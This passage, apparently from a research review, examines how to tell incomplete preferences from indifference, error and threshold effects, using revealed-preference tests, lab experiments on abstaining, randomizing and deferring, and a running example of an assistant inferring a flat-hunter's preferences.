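The four choices in the table also fit the person from earlier who has a single utility function but misses differences of 0.4 or less. R. Duncan Luce modelled such people in 1956 with a semiorder, in which the person prefers x to y exactly when U(x) − U(y) is greater than a threshold δ. Eliaz and Ok's rule would classify A and B as incomparable for this person too.

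Whether this is a mistake depends on what one wants to know. *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022) treats Luce's threshold preferences as one kind of incomplete preference. For an assistant, the two conditions differ in how much the user could lose from a wrong choice. The user with the threshold loses very little if the assistant picks the wrong flat, because the two flats are nearly equal in value. The user with the range of weights could lose two points, measured by the weight they later settle on.

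A bigger improvement to A helps an observer tell incomplete preferences from a fixed threshold for noticing differences, even without knowing any utilities. Let A++ be A with a space score of 9. The user with the range of weights prefers A++ to A+ and A+ to A, but does not rank B against any of the three. A fixed threshold δ cannot produce this pattern. If the user preferred one option to another only when its utility was more than δ higher, A++ would be more than 2δ above A, and B could not be within δ of both.

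But the threshold may not be fixed. People may notice half a point of extra space between two otherwise identical flats and miss a much larger difference between flats that have little in common. Suppose someone with a fixed weight of 0.5 notices that A+ is better than A, a difference of 0.25. To match the user with the range of weights, they would have to remain unable to rank A and B until A's commute score rose from 3 to nearly 5.9. A would then score about 6.9 to B's 5.5, so they would have to miss a difference of 1.4, almost six times the one they noticed. Choices cannot exclude this explanation, but it becomes less plausible as the improvement needed to rank A above B gets larger.

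### Trades and current homes

Another test looks at sequences of choices. Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, proved that swapping options a person is indifferent between never leads them to a worse outcome, but that swapping options they do not rank can. Suppose the user holds A+. They may swap it for B, since they do not prefer A+ to B, and then swap B for A. The first swap alone did no harm, but after the second they hold A, which they like less than A+. The fixed-weight user would have refused to give up A+ for B.

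Mandler also holds that one-shot choices cannot distinguish indifference from incompleteness. This conflicts with Eliaz and Ok less than it seems to, because both approaches derive the two labels from strict preferences. *The Myth of the Indifference Curve* (Mandler 2025) defines two options as indifferent when they have the same sets of better and worse options, which Eliaz and Ok's rule also requires. Two people with the same strict preferences make the same one-shot choices, whether we label their unranked pairs as indifference or incompleteness. The label becomes useful in a sequence of trades, where it shows which swaps are safe.

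The test assumes that the user's preferences stay the same and that the user judges each trade on its own. A user who changed their mind between trades would make the same swaps, and so would the user with the threshold. A user who remembers having held A+ may refuse the last swap, and an observer would then learn nothing from the sequence.

People's tendency to keep what they have often suggests another test. A user who lives in A may decline to move to B, but if they lived in B, they might decline to move to A or even to A+. In *Rational choice with status quo bias* (2005), Yusufcan Masatlioglu and Efe Ok modelled such a person as having several criteria and leaving the current option only for one that is better on all of them. If where the user lives affects the choice only when the criteria disagree, reluctance to move in either direction would be evidence that A and B are incomparable.

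Costs and habit can also keep people where they are, though some forms of inertia are easy to rule out. A user who just dislikes moving would turn down A+ as well as B when living in A, if the two homes were equally easy to move to. Loss aversion is harder to rule out. Suppose a person has a fixed weight of 0.5 and counts losses double. Moving from A to B would gain them 2.5 points on the commute but lose them 5 on space, and moving from B to A+ would gain them 2.75 but lose them 5. They would refuse both moves but accept A+ in place of A, because they lose nothing by it. The user with the range of weights would make the same decisions. Choices made with no current home do not distinguish the two either, because in Masatlioglu and Ok's model the person then maximises a single overall utility, as the loss-averse person does.

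### Picking differently on different days

Ok and Tserenjigmid start from repeated single picks. Let P(x, S) be how often the person picks x from menu S, and suppose that an undecided person picks each undominated option at least some of the time. They prove that some possibly incomplete preference fits such behaviour exactly when two conditions hold:

- An option that the person sometimes picks from a menu is one they also sometimes pick from any smaller menu that contains it.
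- If, in pairs, the person sometimes picks x against each option that they ever pick from S, then they sometimes pick x from S.

If a user sometimes picks A from {A, B}, sometimes picks B from {A+, B}, and never picks A over A+, their choices match the choice sets in the table, provided "chooses" is read as "sometimes picks".

Ok and Tserenjigmid call passing such a test "necessary, but not sufficient" for the motive it is meant to detect. The test checks only whether the person ever picks each option, not how often. They give the example of someone who picks x over y 99 times in 100, and who more plausibly prefers x and occasionally picks y by mistake. Anyone who picks every option at least once from every menu passes even the stricter test for indifference. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model for learning from comparisons, always gives each option in a pair some chance of being picked,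 so the test would classify a person who chooses as the model predicts as indifferent between everything. One remedy, which Bouacida attributes to Balakrishnan, Ok and Ortoleva, is to ignore options that the person picks less often than some cut-off, though the result then depends on the cut-off.

Changing tastes could also explain the user's choices, and no cut-off rules this out. A user might have complete preferences every day, but with a weight of 0.3 on working days and 0.7 at weekends. Their record of choices would look just like that of a user who never has a settled weight and goes by whatever comes to mind.

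Such a user can also fail the test. The middling flat C beats A when w is below 0.4 and beats B when w is above 0.6, so the user sometimes picks C from either pair. The second condition then requires them to pick C sometimes from {A, B, C}. They never do, because at every acceptable weight either A or B scores higher than C, even though neither dominates it. The assumption that people sometimes pick every undominated option therefore fails for one natural way of choosing between incomparable flats.

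### Scoring imperfect choices

Few people make dozens of choices without a mistake, so a pass-or-fail test is of little use. The Houtman-Maks index (1985) measures how far a person is from a model by counting the fewest choices one must delete for the model to fit the rest.

For the four choices in the first column of the table, the index is 0 for undominated choice with incomplete preferences and only 1 for complete preferences. Without the choice of both flats from {A, B}, the other three choices fit a user who is indifferent between A+ and B and prefers both to A, so complete preferences and a single careless answer would also explain the data.

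Adding A++ makes that explanation less convincing. The four flats A, A+, A++ and B form 11 menus of two or more. The user with the range of weights still scores 0 under undominated choice, but the best complete ranking, which puts A++ and B level at the top, fails on three menus. It predicts that the user will choose only B from {A, B}, {A+, B} and {A, A+, B}, but the user also chooses a version of A from each.

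If a model predicts {A, B} and the person chooses only A, plain deletion discards that choice as if the prediction had failed completely. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2026) extends the Houtman-Maks index to choices of several options, under the name Jaccard-Houtman-Maks. The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two sets by dividing the number of members they share by the number of distinct members in the two sets combined, so {A} and {A, B} overlap by one half.

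A model that permits more behaviour will usually need fewer deletions, even if it is wrong. With three flats, there are 189 ways to choose a non-empty set from each of the three pairs and from the menu of three. Complete preferences produce 13 of these patterns, and allowing incomplete preferences adds six more, including the one in the table. If someone ticked boxes at random, with every pattern equally likely, their choices would fit the complete model about 7% of the time and the more permissive one about 10% of the time. The gap between the numbers of patterns the two models allow widens quickly as options are added. For six options, *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* counts 4,683 complete rankings with ties allowed and 130,023 partial orders. Under undominated choice, each partial order produces a different pattern of choices.

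Researchers therefore compare people with simulated random choosers. *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* generated 100,000 of them, each choosing from 50 menus. When they had to choose something every time, none came closer than 25 deletions to complete preferences or 23 to undominated choice. When they could also defer, one came within 18 deletions of a model in which people choose only if one option is best. The study counted a real person as well explained at 10 deletions or fewer, far fewer than any random chooser needed under any of the models. It also resolved ties in favour of complete preferences, which is sensible because the more permissive models would otherwise get credit for people whom the simpler model explains equally well.

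### What an assistant's logs contain

An assistant's records usually contain much less information than any of these tests requires. A log of flat searches, for example, contains at most one pick from each menu, and the menus almost never repeat because flats are let and new ones appear.

The assistant has to decide what a single pick means. If it treats the pick as the only flat the user would have accepted, Eliaz and Ok's axiom becomes equivalent to WARP. Their axiom compares an option with every chosen option, while WARP compares it with just one, and here only one is chosen. Their axiom can then no longer accommodate choices that WARP excludes. If the assistant instead treats the pick as one of possibly several acceptable flats, every record of choices is consistent with a user who is indifferent between all flats, so no record could be evidence against completeness.

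Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, study the case where the observer does not control the menus. They show that testing whether choices fit a preference becomes computationally hard when the preference need not be complete, and may even require infinitely many observations. They also offer methods for cases where the observer sees only some of the options a person would choose from a menu.

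Extra assumptions can make single picks informative. Suppose the log shows that the user picked A from {A, B} and later picked B from {A+, B}. These picks alone are consistent with indifference between all three flats. But if the assistant also assumes that more space with the same commute is always better, then A+ is better than A, and no complete and transitive preference fits both picks. This conclusion holds only if the user did not pick by mistake, could detect the differences between the flats, and did not change their mind between picks. B must also still be on the market for the second pick, or the assistant must treat a similar flat as if it were B. If users could tick every listing they would accept, the log would be closer to a choice set, though some users will tick a flat just because they want to see it.

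## How often do people show incomplete preferences in experiments?

An assistant's log doesn't record that a user cannot rank two flats, but experimenters have let people show this by answering "I don't know", leaving the choice to a chance device, paying to postpone it, or picking several options at once. Between about 10% and 87% of participants show some incompleteness, depending on the method. Much of that spread probably comes from what the experimenters counted as incompleteness, rather than from differences between the participants.

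### Saying "I don't know"

Nielsen and Rigotti asked people online to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day three days later would be a verb. One gamble paid $14 if it was not a verb and $2 if it was. Another paid $9 or $11. Participants compared each of these with the same 25 gambles. For every pair, they could rank one gamble above the other, rank them exactly the same, or say they did not know how they ranked them.

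When participants can decline to rank a pair of options, designing a payment rule is hard. If a coin toss settles every pair they decline to rank, those who like coin tosses will decline more often. Nielsen and Rigotti instead told participants that an algorithm would learn from their rankings and then choose for them between two gambles they had not compared. The algorithm ignored any pair a participant had declined to rank, so participants had a reason to rank the pairs they were sure about but not to guess at the rest. One in ten participants received a bonus, averaging $12.10.

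The study had over 1,300 participants. In the main sample of 639, 39% said "I don't know" at least once, but that answer made up only about 3% of the sample's responses. Those who gave it did so for an average of 3.3 pairs out of 50, and nobody did so for more than 17.

Participants seem to have distinguished not knowing from being indifferent. When they compared a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. The gambles they could not rank also differed more from the reference gamble than the ones they ranked equally. If each gamble's two payments are treated as coordinates, the average distance from the $14-or-$2 gamble was 9.2 for gambles they could not rank and 6.0 for those they ranked equally. People who merely overlook small differences should have trouble ranking similar gambles rather than dissimilar ones, though two very different gambles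 can still be almost equal in value.

The main doubt concerns the payment rule. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025), which cites a 2024 version of the study, objects that honest answers were not guaranteed to be a participant's best strategy. It adds that someone who would rather have a coin toss than either gamble had no way to teach the algorithm this. Nielsen and Rigotti accept that, in theory, their rule does not fully guarantee honest answers. But when they paid the same people in the standard way for picking a gamble, the picks matched 86% of the strict rankings those people gave under the new rule.

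Unsettled beliefs explain little of the incompleteness that Nielsen and Rigotti found. Among participants who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% said "I don't know" at least once, compared with 36% of those who were sure. When Nielsen and Rigotti told about 300 new participants the exact odds, 37% said it at least once. They conclude that most of the incompleteness came from unsettled attitudes to risk.

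The share rose to 76% among another 200 participants, who saw harder comparisons. Some payments were hidden behind symbols, and others were arithmetic expressions containing those symbols, so nobody could work out what the gambles paid. About half of the participants said "I don't know" to each of the arithmetic questions, and 36% did so when two plain symbols hid different payments. In Sen's terms, this is tentative incompleteness. The result shows that people will say "I don't know" when they lack facts, but it is much weaker evidence on whether complexity makes them unsure of their tastes.

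### Do reversals reveal hidden incompleteness?

Nielsen and Rigotti also had every participant choose from the same pairs without the option to abstain. When participants had ranked one gamble higher while free to abstain, they picked the other one 14% of the time when forced to choose. About 95% of participants did this at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals are indirect evidence of incompleteness that people are unaware of. Counting the reversals along with the direct reports would bring the share of participants with incomplete preferences to 98%.

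Ordinary slips could produce nearly the same figure. A typical participant gave about 45 strict rankings that a forced choice could contradict. Suppose someone has complete preferences but gives the wrong answer one time in 30, at random. Each pair appears once in each version, so the chance of a mismatch is 2 × 1/30 × 29/30, or about 6.4%. The chance of at least one mismatch in 45 pairs is then

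1 − 0.936⁴⁵ ≈ 95%.

Participants appear to have made mistakes more often than that. About 6% ranked a gamble above or below itself, and when one gamble paid more whatever the word turned out to be, participants failed to rank it higher 11% of the time. A few careless people may have made many of these mistakes, in which case more of the others would show no reversals. Even so, a figure that error alone could nearly produce is poor evidence of incompleteness.

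Better evidence is that the pairs some participants declined to rank were largely the same pairs on which others reversed themselves, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two reference gambles. But error could also explain this, if people are most likely both to make mistakes and to say "I don't know" when two gambles are close in value. Nielsen and Rigotti concede that their data cannot distinguish incomplete preferences from random variation in choices. Asking people to rank the same pairs twice, with the option to abstain both times, would at least show how often they reverse themselves when they aren't forced to choose.

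Forced choices also violated transitivity more often, at 4.0% compared with 1.7% for strict rankings in the free version, or 3.3% when violations involving indifference are included. Of the forced violations, 29% involved a pair that the participant had called equal or unrankable when free to do so, but so did 22% of the transitive choices. An option to abstain will also remove some violations whatever their cause, because people use it on the pairs they are least sure about.

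### Letting chance decide

An experimenter can offer to choose between two options for people, instead of asking whether they can rank them. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, the working paper for their later article, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) describe a choice between two urns of 100 red and black balls. Drawing a ball of the participant's chosen colour won €15. Participants knew urn A's contents, which changed from all red to all black in steps of five balls over 21 decisions. They didn't know urn B's contents, which stayed the same. In each decision, they could choose an urn or tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a fair random device chose for them.

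A person with a single estimate for Urn B can be indifferent in at most one of the 21 decisions. Someone who thinks Urn B might have anywhere from 40 to 60 winning balls, and favours no number in that range, cannot rank it against an Urn A with 45, 50 or 55. This person resembles the flat-hunter who was unsure whether a new train line would open. About half the participants used the random device more than once.

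Carelessness does not seem to explain the pattern. In a control experiment that replaced the unknown urn with a sure payment, participants hardly ever used the device more than once. The pattern also persisted when Cettolin and Riedl raised the prize for the unknown urn.

A harder objection is that people may value the random device for its own sake. Someone with complete preferences who dislikes unknown odds can still like a mix of the two urns, because it makes the outcome depend less on the unknown one. That person should be willing to pay at least a little for the mix, whereas someone who used the device only to avoid choosing need not be. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019) reports a follow-up that measured this willingness to pay. Of the people with the unusual pattern, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third behaved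 as if they liked randomizing, and the rest fitted both explanations. So roughly a quarter of all participants showed incompleteness that a liking for randomizing did not explain, or a third if we include the ambiguous cases. The follow-up might still have missed a liking for the mix that was worth less than the smallest price offered.

### Ranges instead of single answers

Other experiments measure the size of the gap in someone's preferences. They use a price list, which compares one fixed option with another that improves from row to row, and ask where the participant would switch. A price list for flats could hold B fixed and raise A's commute score. The user with a fixed weight of 0.5 would switch to A as soon as the score rose above 3. The user with weights from 0.3 to 0.7 would have no preference until it reached nearly 5.9, and a single switch point would not show this range.

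Robin Cubitt, Daniel Navarro-Martinez and Chris Starmer (2015) let participants mark the rows where they were unsure of their preference. Nielsen and Rigotti report that 87% did so at least once. Participants also had to give a single switch point, and only this affected their payment, so the 87% may include people who had a preference but were not very confident in it.

In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2023) gave people a financial incentive to report a range. In each row of one task, participants could choose a fixed sum, an even chance of $20 or nothing, or a random mix of the two. Most participants chose to randomize in most questions, over ranges that Agranov and Ortoleva call "very large". Nielsen and Rigotti report that 50–75% of participants randomized over several consecutive rows, as someone with imprecise preferences might. Nearly everyone who switched back and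 forth on an ordinary price list also had such ranges, so some apparent mistakes in standard experiments may not be mistakes. Agranov and Ortoleva describe the behaviour as a preference for randomization, but the ranges alone cannot show whether the people who randomized liked the mix or could not rank the two options.

Halevy and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They showed 218 students at the University of Toronto pairs of shapes and let them bet on which was larger, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. Students could pick a bet themselves or have the computer pick one at odds they set. For each bet, they also said what chance of winning the same prize they considered as good as the bet. They could answer with one number or a range. If a lottery with odds inside the range came up, they had an even chance of playing the lottery or the bet.

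The analysis assumes that preferences are convex, which means that if two prospects are each at least as good as a third, any mix of those two is too. This assumption is consistent with most accounts of why someone with complete preferences would like to randomize. Suppose a student gives the range 45% to 55% for both bets.

1. At 55%, the student took an even mix of the left bet and the lottery instead of the lottery alone. If their preferences are complete, this mix is at least as good to them as a 55% chance of winning.
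2. The same holds for the mix of the right bet and the lottery.
3. By convexity, an even mix of those two mixes is also at least as good as a 55% chance.
4. But exactly one of the two bets must win, so an even mix of the bets wins half the time. The combined mix therefore wins with probability ½ × 50% + ½ × 55% = 52.5%, which is worse than 55%.

So the answers rule out preferences that are both complete and convex. Incomplete preferences avoid the contradiction at step 1, because a student who cannot rank the bet against the lottery may take the mix without considering it at least as good as the lottery.

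Students gave at least one range in 41% of rounds, and in 43% of those rounds their answers were inconsistent with complete, convex preferences. When they chose to mix the two bets on the shapes, indifference could explain 32% of cases and convexity another 38%, but neither could explain the remaining 30%. Overall, 73% of students were inconsistent in this way at least once, but that figure is as vulnerable to slips as the 95% figure for reversals. The share who were inconsistent in three or more of the 12 rounds is more informative. It was 42% among all students and 30% among those who passed three easy checks. In rounds with a range, the average violation was 14 percentage points, which is too large to be explained by a slightly misplaced slider.

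All of these students wanted to bet on the larger shape, and they could have found out which it was by measuring. The experiment therefore covers only incompleteness that comes from unsettled beliefs, while Nielsen and Rigotti traced most of the incompleteness in the gambles they studied to tastes.

### Postponing the choice or picking several options

In a 2006 working paper, Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer let people postpone choosing between a gamble and a sure sum until a later session. According to Cettolin and Riedl, participants did so even when it cost them a little. Indifference cannot explain this, since a person who finds two options equally good gains nothing by paying to choose later. Danan and Ziegelmeyer took it as evidence of "true indecisiveness", but the experiment does not rule out that participants had complete preferences and paid to wait because they expected to change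 their mind or learn something by the next session. In the headset experiments of Costa-Gomes and colleagues, 35% of participants paid to defer at least one choice.

Gerasimou used everyday goods and let participants pick several options from each menu. The 282 participants saw 50 menus drawn from six options, each a pair of £10 gift cards for places such as supermarkets and coffee shops. Half had to pick something from every menu, and the others could postpone choosing at a small expected cost. *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab*, an earlier draft, describes the incentives. The experimenters drew one menu for payment and let participants make a final choice from it. Participants who then wanted something they had not picked the first time lost part of their cash, while those who had picked everything received an option at random. Participants therefore did best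 by picking all of their favourites and nothing else.

In the version published in 2026, about 55% of participants fit one of three models well. Complete preferences were the best fit for 33% of participants and incomplete preferences for 22%, or two in five of those who fit any model. In the September 2025 version, Gerasimou also found that indifference accounted for up to 19% of all comparisons on average in the recovered preferences.

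The 22% figure comes from comparing models, not from participants' own reports. Since the models with incomplete preferences allow more patterns of choice, a person with complete preferences who answered a few questions carelessly could be misclassified as having incomplete ones. The earlier draft attributed the choices of another 10% of participants to other habits, such as settling for anything good enough or liking a random draw. About 45% of participants fitted none of the three models well, so their preferences could be complete or incomplete.

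### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Options | What counts as showing incompleteness | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (1985, 1987) | Gambles and sure sums | Answering "I do not know", after which the experimenter chose | About 10% |
| Gerasimou | Gift cards | Choices that fit a model of incomplete preferences best | 22% |
| Nielsen and Rigotti | Gambles | Declining to rank a pair at least once | 39%, or 76% with payments hidden |
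| Cettolin and Riedl | Known and unknown odds | Using the random device more than once | About half, and about a quarter after the price test |
| Agranov and Ortoleva | Gambles and sure sums | Randomizing over several consecutive rows | 50–75% |
| Halevy and colleagues | Bets on shapes | Answers that complete, convex preferences rule out | 73% at least once, 42% in three or more rounds |
| Cubitt and colleagues | Price lists | Marking any row as unsure | 87% |

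Most of these figures count people who showed incompleteness at least once, so they tend to rise with the number of questions. They also depend on which pairs the experimenter chose. The user with weights from 0.3 to 0.7 cannot rank five of the six pairs among A, B, A+ and C. The same user would rank every pair among A, A+ and A++, which differ only in space. A finding that people are undecided about 3% of comparisons therefore depends as much on the gambles they were shown as on the people themselves.

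The rate of abstention also depends on its consequences. The lowest figure comes from the early experiments by Michèle Cohen and colleagues, who chose for participants who said they did not know, which may have discouraged that answer. The highest comes from an experiment where expressing doubt had no consequences. A fee for postponing discourages people who are indifferent, but also people who are truly undecided but think the decision too minor to pay for. A free random draw attracts people who enjoy leaving a choice to chance.

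Complexity itself seems to make people more likely to show incomplete preferences. Halevy and colleagues compared a pair of squares with a pair of rectangles that had almost exactly the same areas. Students judged the two pairs about equally well, with 58% of bets correct for the squares and 55% for the rectangles. But 54% gave a range for the rectangles, where they had to weigh two different side lengths, compared with 32% for the squares. Answers inconsistent with complete, convex preferences were also more common for the rectangles, at 28% compared with 19%. Half of the students said that each bet on the squares was exactly as good as an even chance, treating a hard comparison as a tie, while only 18% did so for the rectangles.

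The experiments cannot show how higher stakes would affect the results. The prizes were all small, and the studies differed in so many other ways that we would learn little about the effect of prize size by comparing them. Each answer also had only a small chance of affecting a participant's payment, so participants had little reason to think hard about a difficult pair.

### Homes, careers and medical care

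Gambles are useful to experimenters because everyone prefers more money, so any remaining hesitation must come from beliefs or attitudes to risk. For the same reason, the results are a poor guide to how a patient weighs a longer life against worse side effects. Cettolin and Riedl's urns resemble one part of medical decisions, the choice between an established treatment with a known success rate and a new one whose success rate is unknown. Gift cards involve tastes for goods, but each card has a price printed on it, and a poor choice costs at most a few pounds.

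Incompleteness should be more common in larger decisions, such as choosing a home or a career, because the options differ in many ways at once and can be far apart. People in Nielsen and Rigotti's data had the most trouble with options that were far apart, and Nielsen and Rigotti conjecture that goods with several dimensions would reveal more incompleteness than their gambles did. But people spend weeks choosing a home, visiting places and talking to others, and by the end they may have settled trade-offs that a participant with ten seconds per question would leave open. Without experiments on such choices, we don't know which effect is larger. The answer matters for measuring well-being. *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off* (Burone and Decancq, 2026) shows that if people cannot settle such trade-offs, their choices place their well-being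 only within a range, and anyone who wants a full ranking of who is worst off has to add a value judgement.

The 3% figure would probably mislead an assistant even if it carried over to flats. Nielsen and Rigotti's list included some gambles that almost anyone would rank, just as a property website includes many flats that are plainly worse than others at the same rent. If an assistant removes every flat that the user likes less than another, the user won't prefer any remaining flat to any other. Every pair on the shortlist will then be either tied or incomparable, even if such pairs were rare among the original listings.

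## Why do people put off choosing, and what does it tell an observer?

Eldar Shafir, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky tell a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who found two attractive encyclopedias in a bookshop, struggled to choose between them, and bought neither. He would happily have bought either one if it had been the only one there. A user who looks through a shortlist of flats and rents nothing may be stuck for the same reason. But people also put off choosing because they like none of the options, or because there are too many to look through. An assistant that gets the reason wrong may respond badly, for example by searching for more flats when the user already has two good ones.

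### Adding a second good option

Tversky and Shafir's *Choice under Conflict* (1992) tested whether an extra option can make people less likely to choose. In one problem, people imagined passing a shop with a one-day sale on CD players. When the shop offered only a popular Sony for $99, 66% said they would buy it and 34% would wait, according to UXmatters' *The Nature of Choice Sets and Their Affect on Decision Making* (2011). When it also offered a top-of-the-line Aiwa for $169, 46% said they would wait. When the second player was instead an inferior Aiwa at its regular price of $105, only 24% said they would wait.

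Someone with complete preferences who would buy the Sony on its own should not wait just because an Aiwa is also on sale. They should buy whichever they prefer. Being unable to rank the two players would explain why more people waited when both were on sale, but not why 34% waited when there was only one.

*Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option* (Dhar, 1997) found the same pattern with other products. This could be because two good offers lead people to expect more good offers elsewhere. To rule this out, Dhar showed 300 students the same five products before offering them one or two. On average, about 36% declined to choose when offered one product, 47% when offered two equally attractive ones, and 18% when the second was clearly inferior.

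Two of Dhar's other studies suggest that people deferred for reasons other than disliking the options. When students could take both of two attractive options, the share who declined to choose was 21 percentage points lower. Practice at putting a dollar value on each feature reduced deferral by 15 points when the options were equally attractive, but by only 3 points when one was clearly better.

Deferral rose about as much when the options differed in two features as when they differed in four, and it also rose when all the differences were minor. Dhar concluded that people put off choosing when two options are close in overall attractiveness. That would include people who are nearly indifferent, so incomparability is still not the obvious explanation. The choices were also hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by waiting.

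The effect of decision conflict on deferral may not be reliable. Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023), in *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, reported 40 replications with 26,703 participants, covering the main results of Tversky and Shafir, of Dhar, and of a 1998 study by Mary Frances Luce. They found that the replications cast doubt on the earlier research and that a robust link between conflict and deferral has yet to be shown, even though Simonson had helped to develop the original account. Some people may still defer because they cannot rank their options, but an assistant should not assume that a user is more likely to wait just because the shortlist has two good flats on it.

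Other features of a decision may matter more. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* reports seven experiments in which people put off important decisions more than unimportant ones, even when waiting cost money and brought no benefit. They did not do this when one option was clearly the best. *Decide To Defer* (2023), a conference poster on an experiment with 45 people, reports that the strongest predictor of deferral was how poor the options were on average, and that similarity between the options was a weaker predictor.

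### Three models of deferral

In *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral* (2016), Gerasimou turned three common explanations for putting off a choice into models that make different predictions. The *Economic Journal* published the final version in 2018.

- **Undesirability.** The person has complete preferences and a fixed threshold. They take the best option on the menu if it is strictly better than the threshold, and otherwise defer.
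- **Indecisiveness.** The person's preferences may be incomplete. They take an option if it is at least as good as every other option on the menu, and defer if there is no such option.
- **Overload.** The person has complete preferences but a limit on how complex a menu they will consider. They take the best option if the menu is within the limit, and otherwise defer. Complexity might mean the number of options or the time needed to go through them, and adding an option never reduces it.

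In all three models, the choices people do make satisfy WARP. The user with weights from 0.3 to 0.7 violated WARP earlier because they chose every undominated flat. Under the indecisiveness model, the same user takes A+ from {A+, A} but defers when offered {A, B} or {A+, A, B}, so none of their choices conflict.

The models differ in what happens when the menu changes. Under undesirability, a person who defers on a menu also defers on any smaller menu drawn from it, since removing flats cannot make the rest good enough. Under overload, a person who defers on a menu also defers on any larger menu that contains it. Under indecisiveness, removing or adding a flat can end the deferral. Removing B leaves A without a competitor, and adding a flat E that scores 8 on both space and commute gives the user something better than both A and B.

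A user who defers between just two flats may still be overloaded, because the overload model allows some pairs to be more complex than others. However, the model requires that if {A, E} and {E, B} are both simple enough to choose from, {A, B} is too. A user who chooses E over A and E over B, but defers between A and B, therefore fits the indecisiveness model and not the overload model.

None of the models explains why adding a dominated second option made people in the early experiments less likely to wait. In the undesirability and indecisiveness models, adding one makes no difference, and in the overload model it can only make deferral more likely. The indecisiveness model also assumes that people always take an option offered on its own, but a third of those offered only the Sony did not take it. People may have both a threshold and incomplete preferences.

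### Paying to postpone

Costa-Gomes and colleagues ran two experiments at the University of St Andrews in which deferring a choice could cost participants money. Participants saw all 26 possible menus of two or more headsets from a set of five. The headsets had similar prices but different strengths. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the experimenters drew one menu for each participant, who then had to choose from it. One participant in four won the headset they had chosen. Winners who had deferred on that menu paid £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second. Winners who switched from an earlier choice paid £4 and £6 respectively.

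Expecting to change one's mind was a good reason to defer, but disliking all the headsets was not, because everyone had to choose from the drawn menu in the end. In the second experiment, anyone who thought there was more than a one in twelve chance they would switch would save money on average by deferring, even if they already leaned towards one headset.

The 35% who deferred at least once did so on about 12 of the 26 menus on average. They were no more likely to defer on menus of five headsets than on menus of two, which is evidence against overload, at least for such short menus. They deferred about as often in the second experiment as in the first, where participants knew they could try the headsets before their final choice. This suggests that most were not paying for information.

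Costa-Gomes and colleagues mainly tested whether people choose more consistently when they can defer. They looked for cycles, such as choosing headset 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1. In their two experiments combined, 71% of those who could defer had no cycles, compared with 57% of those who had to choose every time (p = 0.018). The gap was also 14 points in each experiment alone, but it wasn't statistically significant in either.

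People who defer also make fewer choices, so they have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Eight participants deferred on all or nearly all menus and could hardly have been inconsistent. To correct for this, Costa-Gomes and colleagues simulated people choosing at random from the same menus as each participant, and subtracted the share of simulated people who were consistent by luck. That share was about 10% for the group that could defer and almost zero for the group that couldn't. After the correction, the figures are 61% and 57%, so most of the original gap may have arisen because people who deferred made fewer choices.

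Better evidence comes from a questionnaire in which participants rated their own indecisiveness. Among those who had to choose every time, 47% of the most indecisive third made choices without cycles, compared with 70% of the least indecisive third. They all faced the same 26 menus, so the number of choices cannot explain the difference. Among those who could defer, the figures were 78% for the most indecisive third and 72% for the least. Being able to defer therefore went with greater consistency only for indecisive people, although this comparison does not correct for the number of choices each group made. Participants also filled in the questionnaire after the experiment, so some may have called themselves indecisive because they had just found the choices hard.

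The first experiment also included menus with a single headset, where deferring could only waste money. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded the 58 participants who deferred on these menus, about 40% of those in that experiment who could defer and had understood the instructions. The exclusion could have favoured the group that could defer, since people who had to choose every time had no chance to make the same mistake. But the results were stronger with the 58 included, and the second experiment, which had no single-headset menus, showed the same gap. The exclusion matters more for estimating how common deferral is. Including the 58 would raise the share who deferred at least once from 35% to about 53%, though many of the 58 may have misunderstood the fee or disliked the headset.

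For 81% of the people who deferred, the indecisiveness model fitted their choices better than a model of complete preferences did, and for 30% it fitted perfectly. This was an easy test, because the only alternative was a model in which people never defer. In a separate experiment with lotteries, people who could defer were no more consistent overall than people who could not.

### What people pick when they cannot wait

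Taking away the option to defer also changes which option wins. *The dynamics of deferred decision* (Bhatia and Mullett, 2016) summarizes experiments by Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson (2003) in which letting people defer took more choices from options that were average in every respect than from options that were excellent in one respect and poor in another. Flat C, which scores 5 for both space and commute, should therefore do better when users have to choose. Suppose that 100 users have to choose, and half pick A and half pick C. If 20 of them would rather have waited, including 15 who picked C, then A leads by 45 to 35 when waiting is allowed.

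One explanation is that C is a safe choice for people who cannot decide how much commute to give up for space, and waiting is even safer. *Rejectable Choice Sets* argues that an option to choose nothing can alter people's choices even if nobody takes it. An assistant that adds a "none of these" button should therefore expect people's choices among the other options to change too.

### Can there be too many options?

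The best-known evidence for choice overload is a study by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000), who set up a tasting table with either 6 or 24 jams in a grocery shop. The larger display attracted more shoppers, but only 3% of those who stopped there bought jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one.

Later experiments generally did not find such a large effect. In 2010, Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments and found an average effect of almost zero, although results varied widely. In 2015, Alexander Chernev and colleagues looked for the causes of this variation and found that larger assortments were more likely to cause overload when the options were hard to compare, when the task was difficult, when people were unsure of their preferences, and when they wanted to choose with little effort rather than browse.

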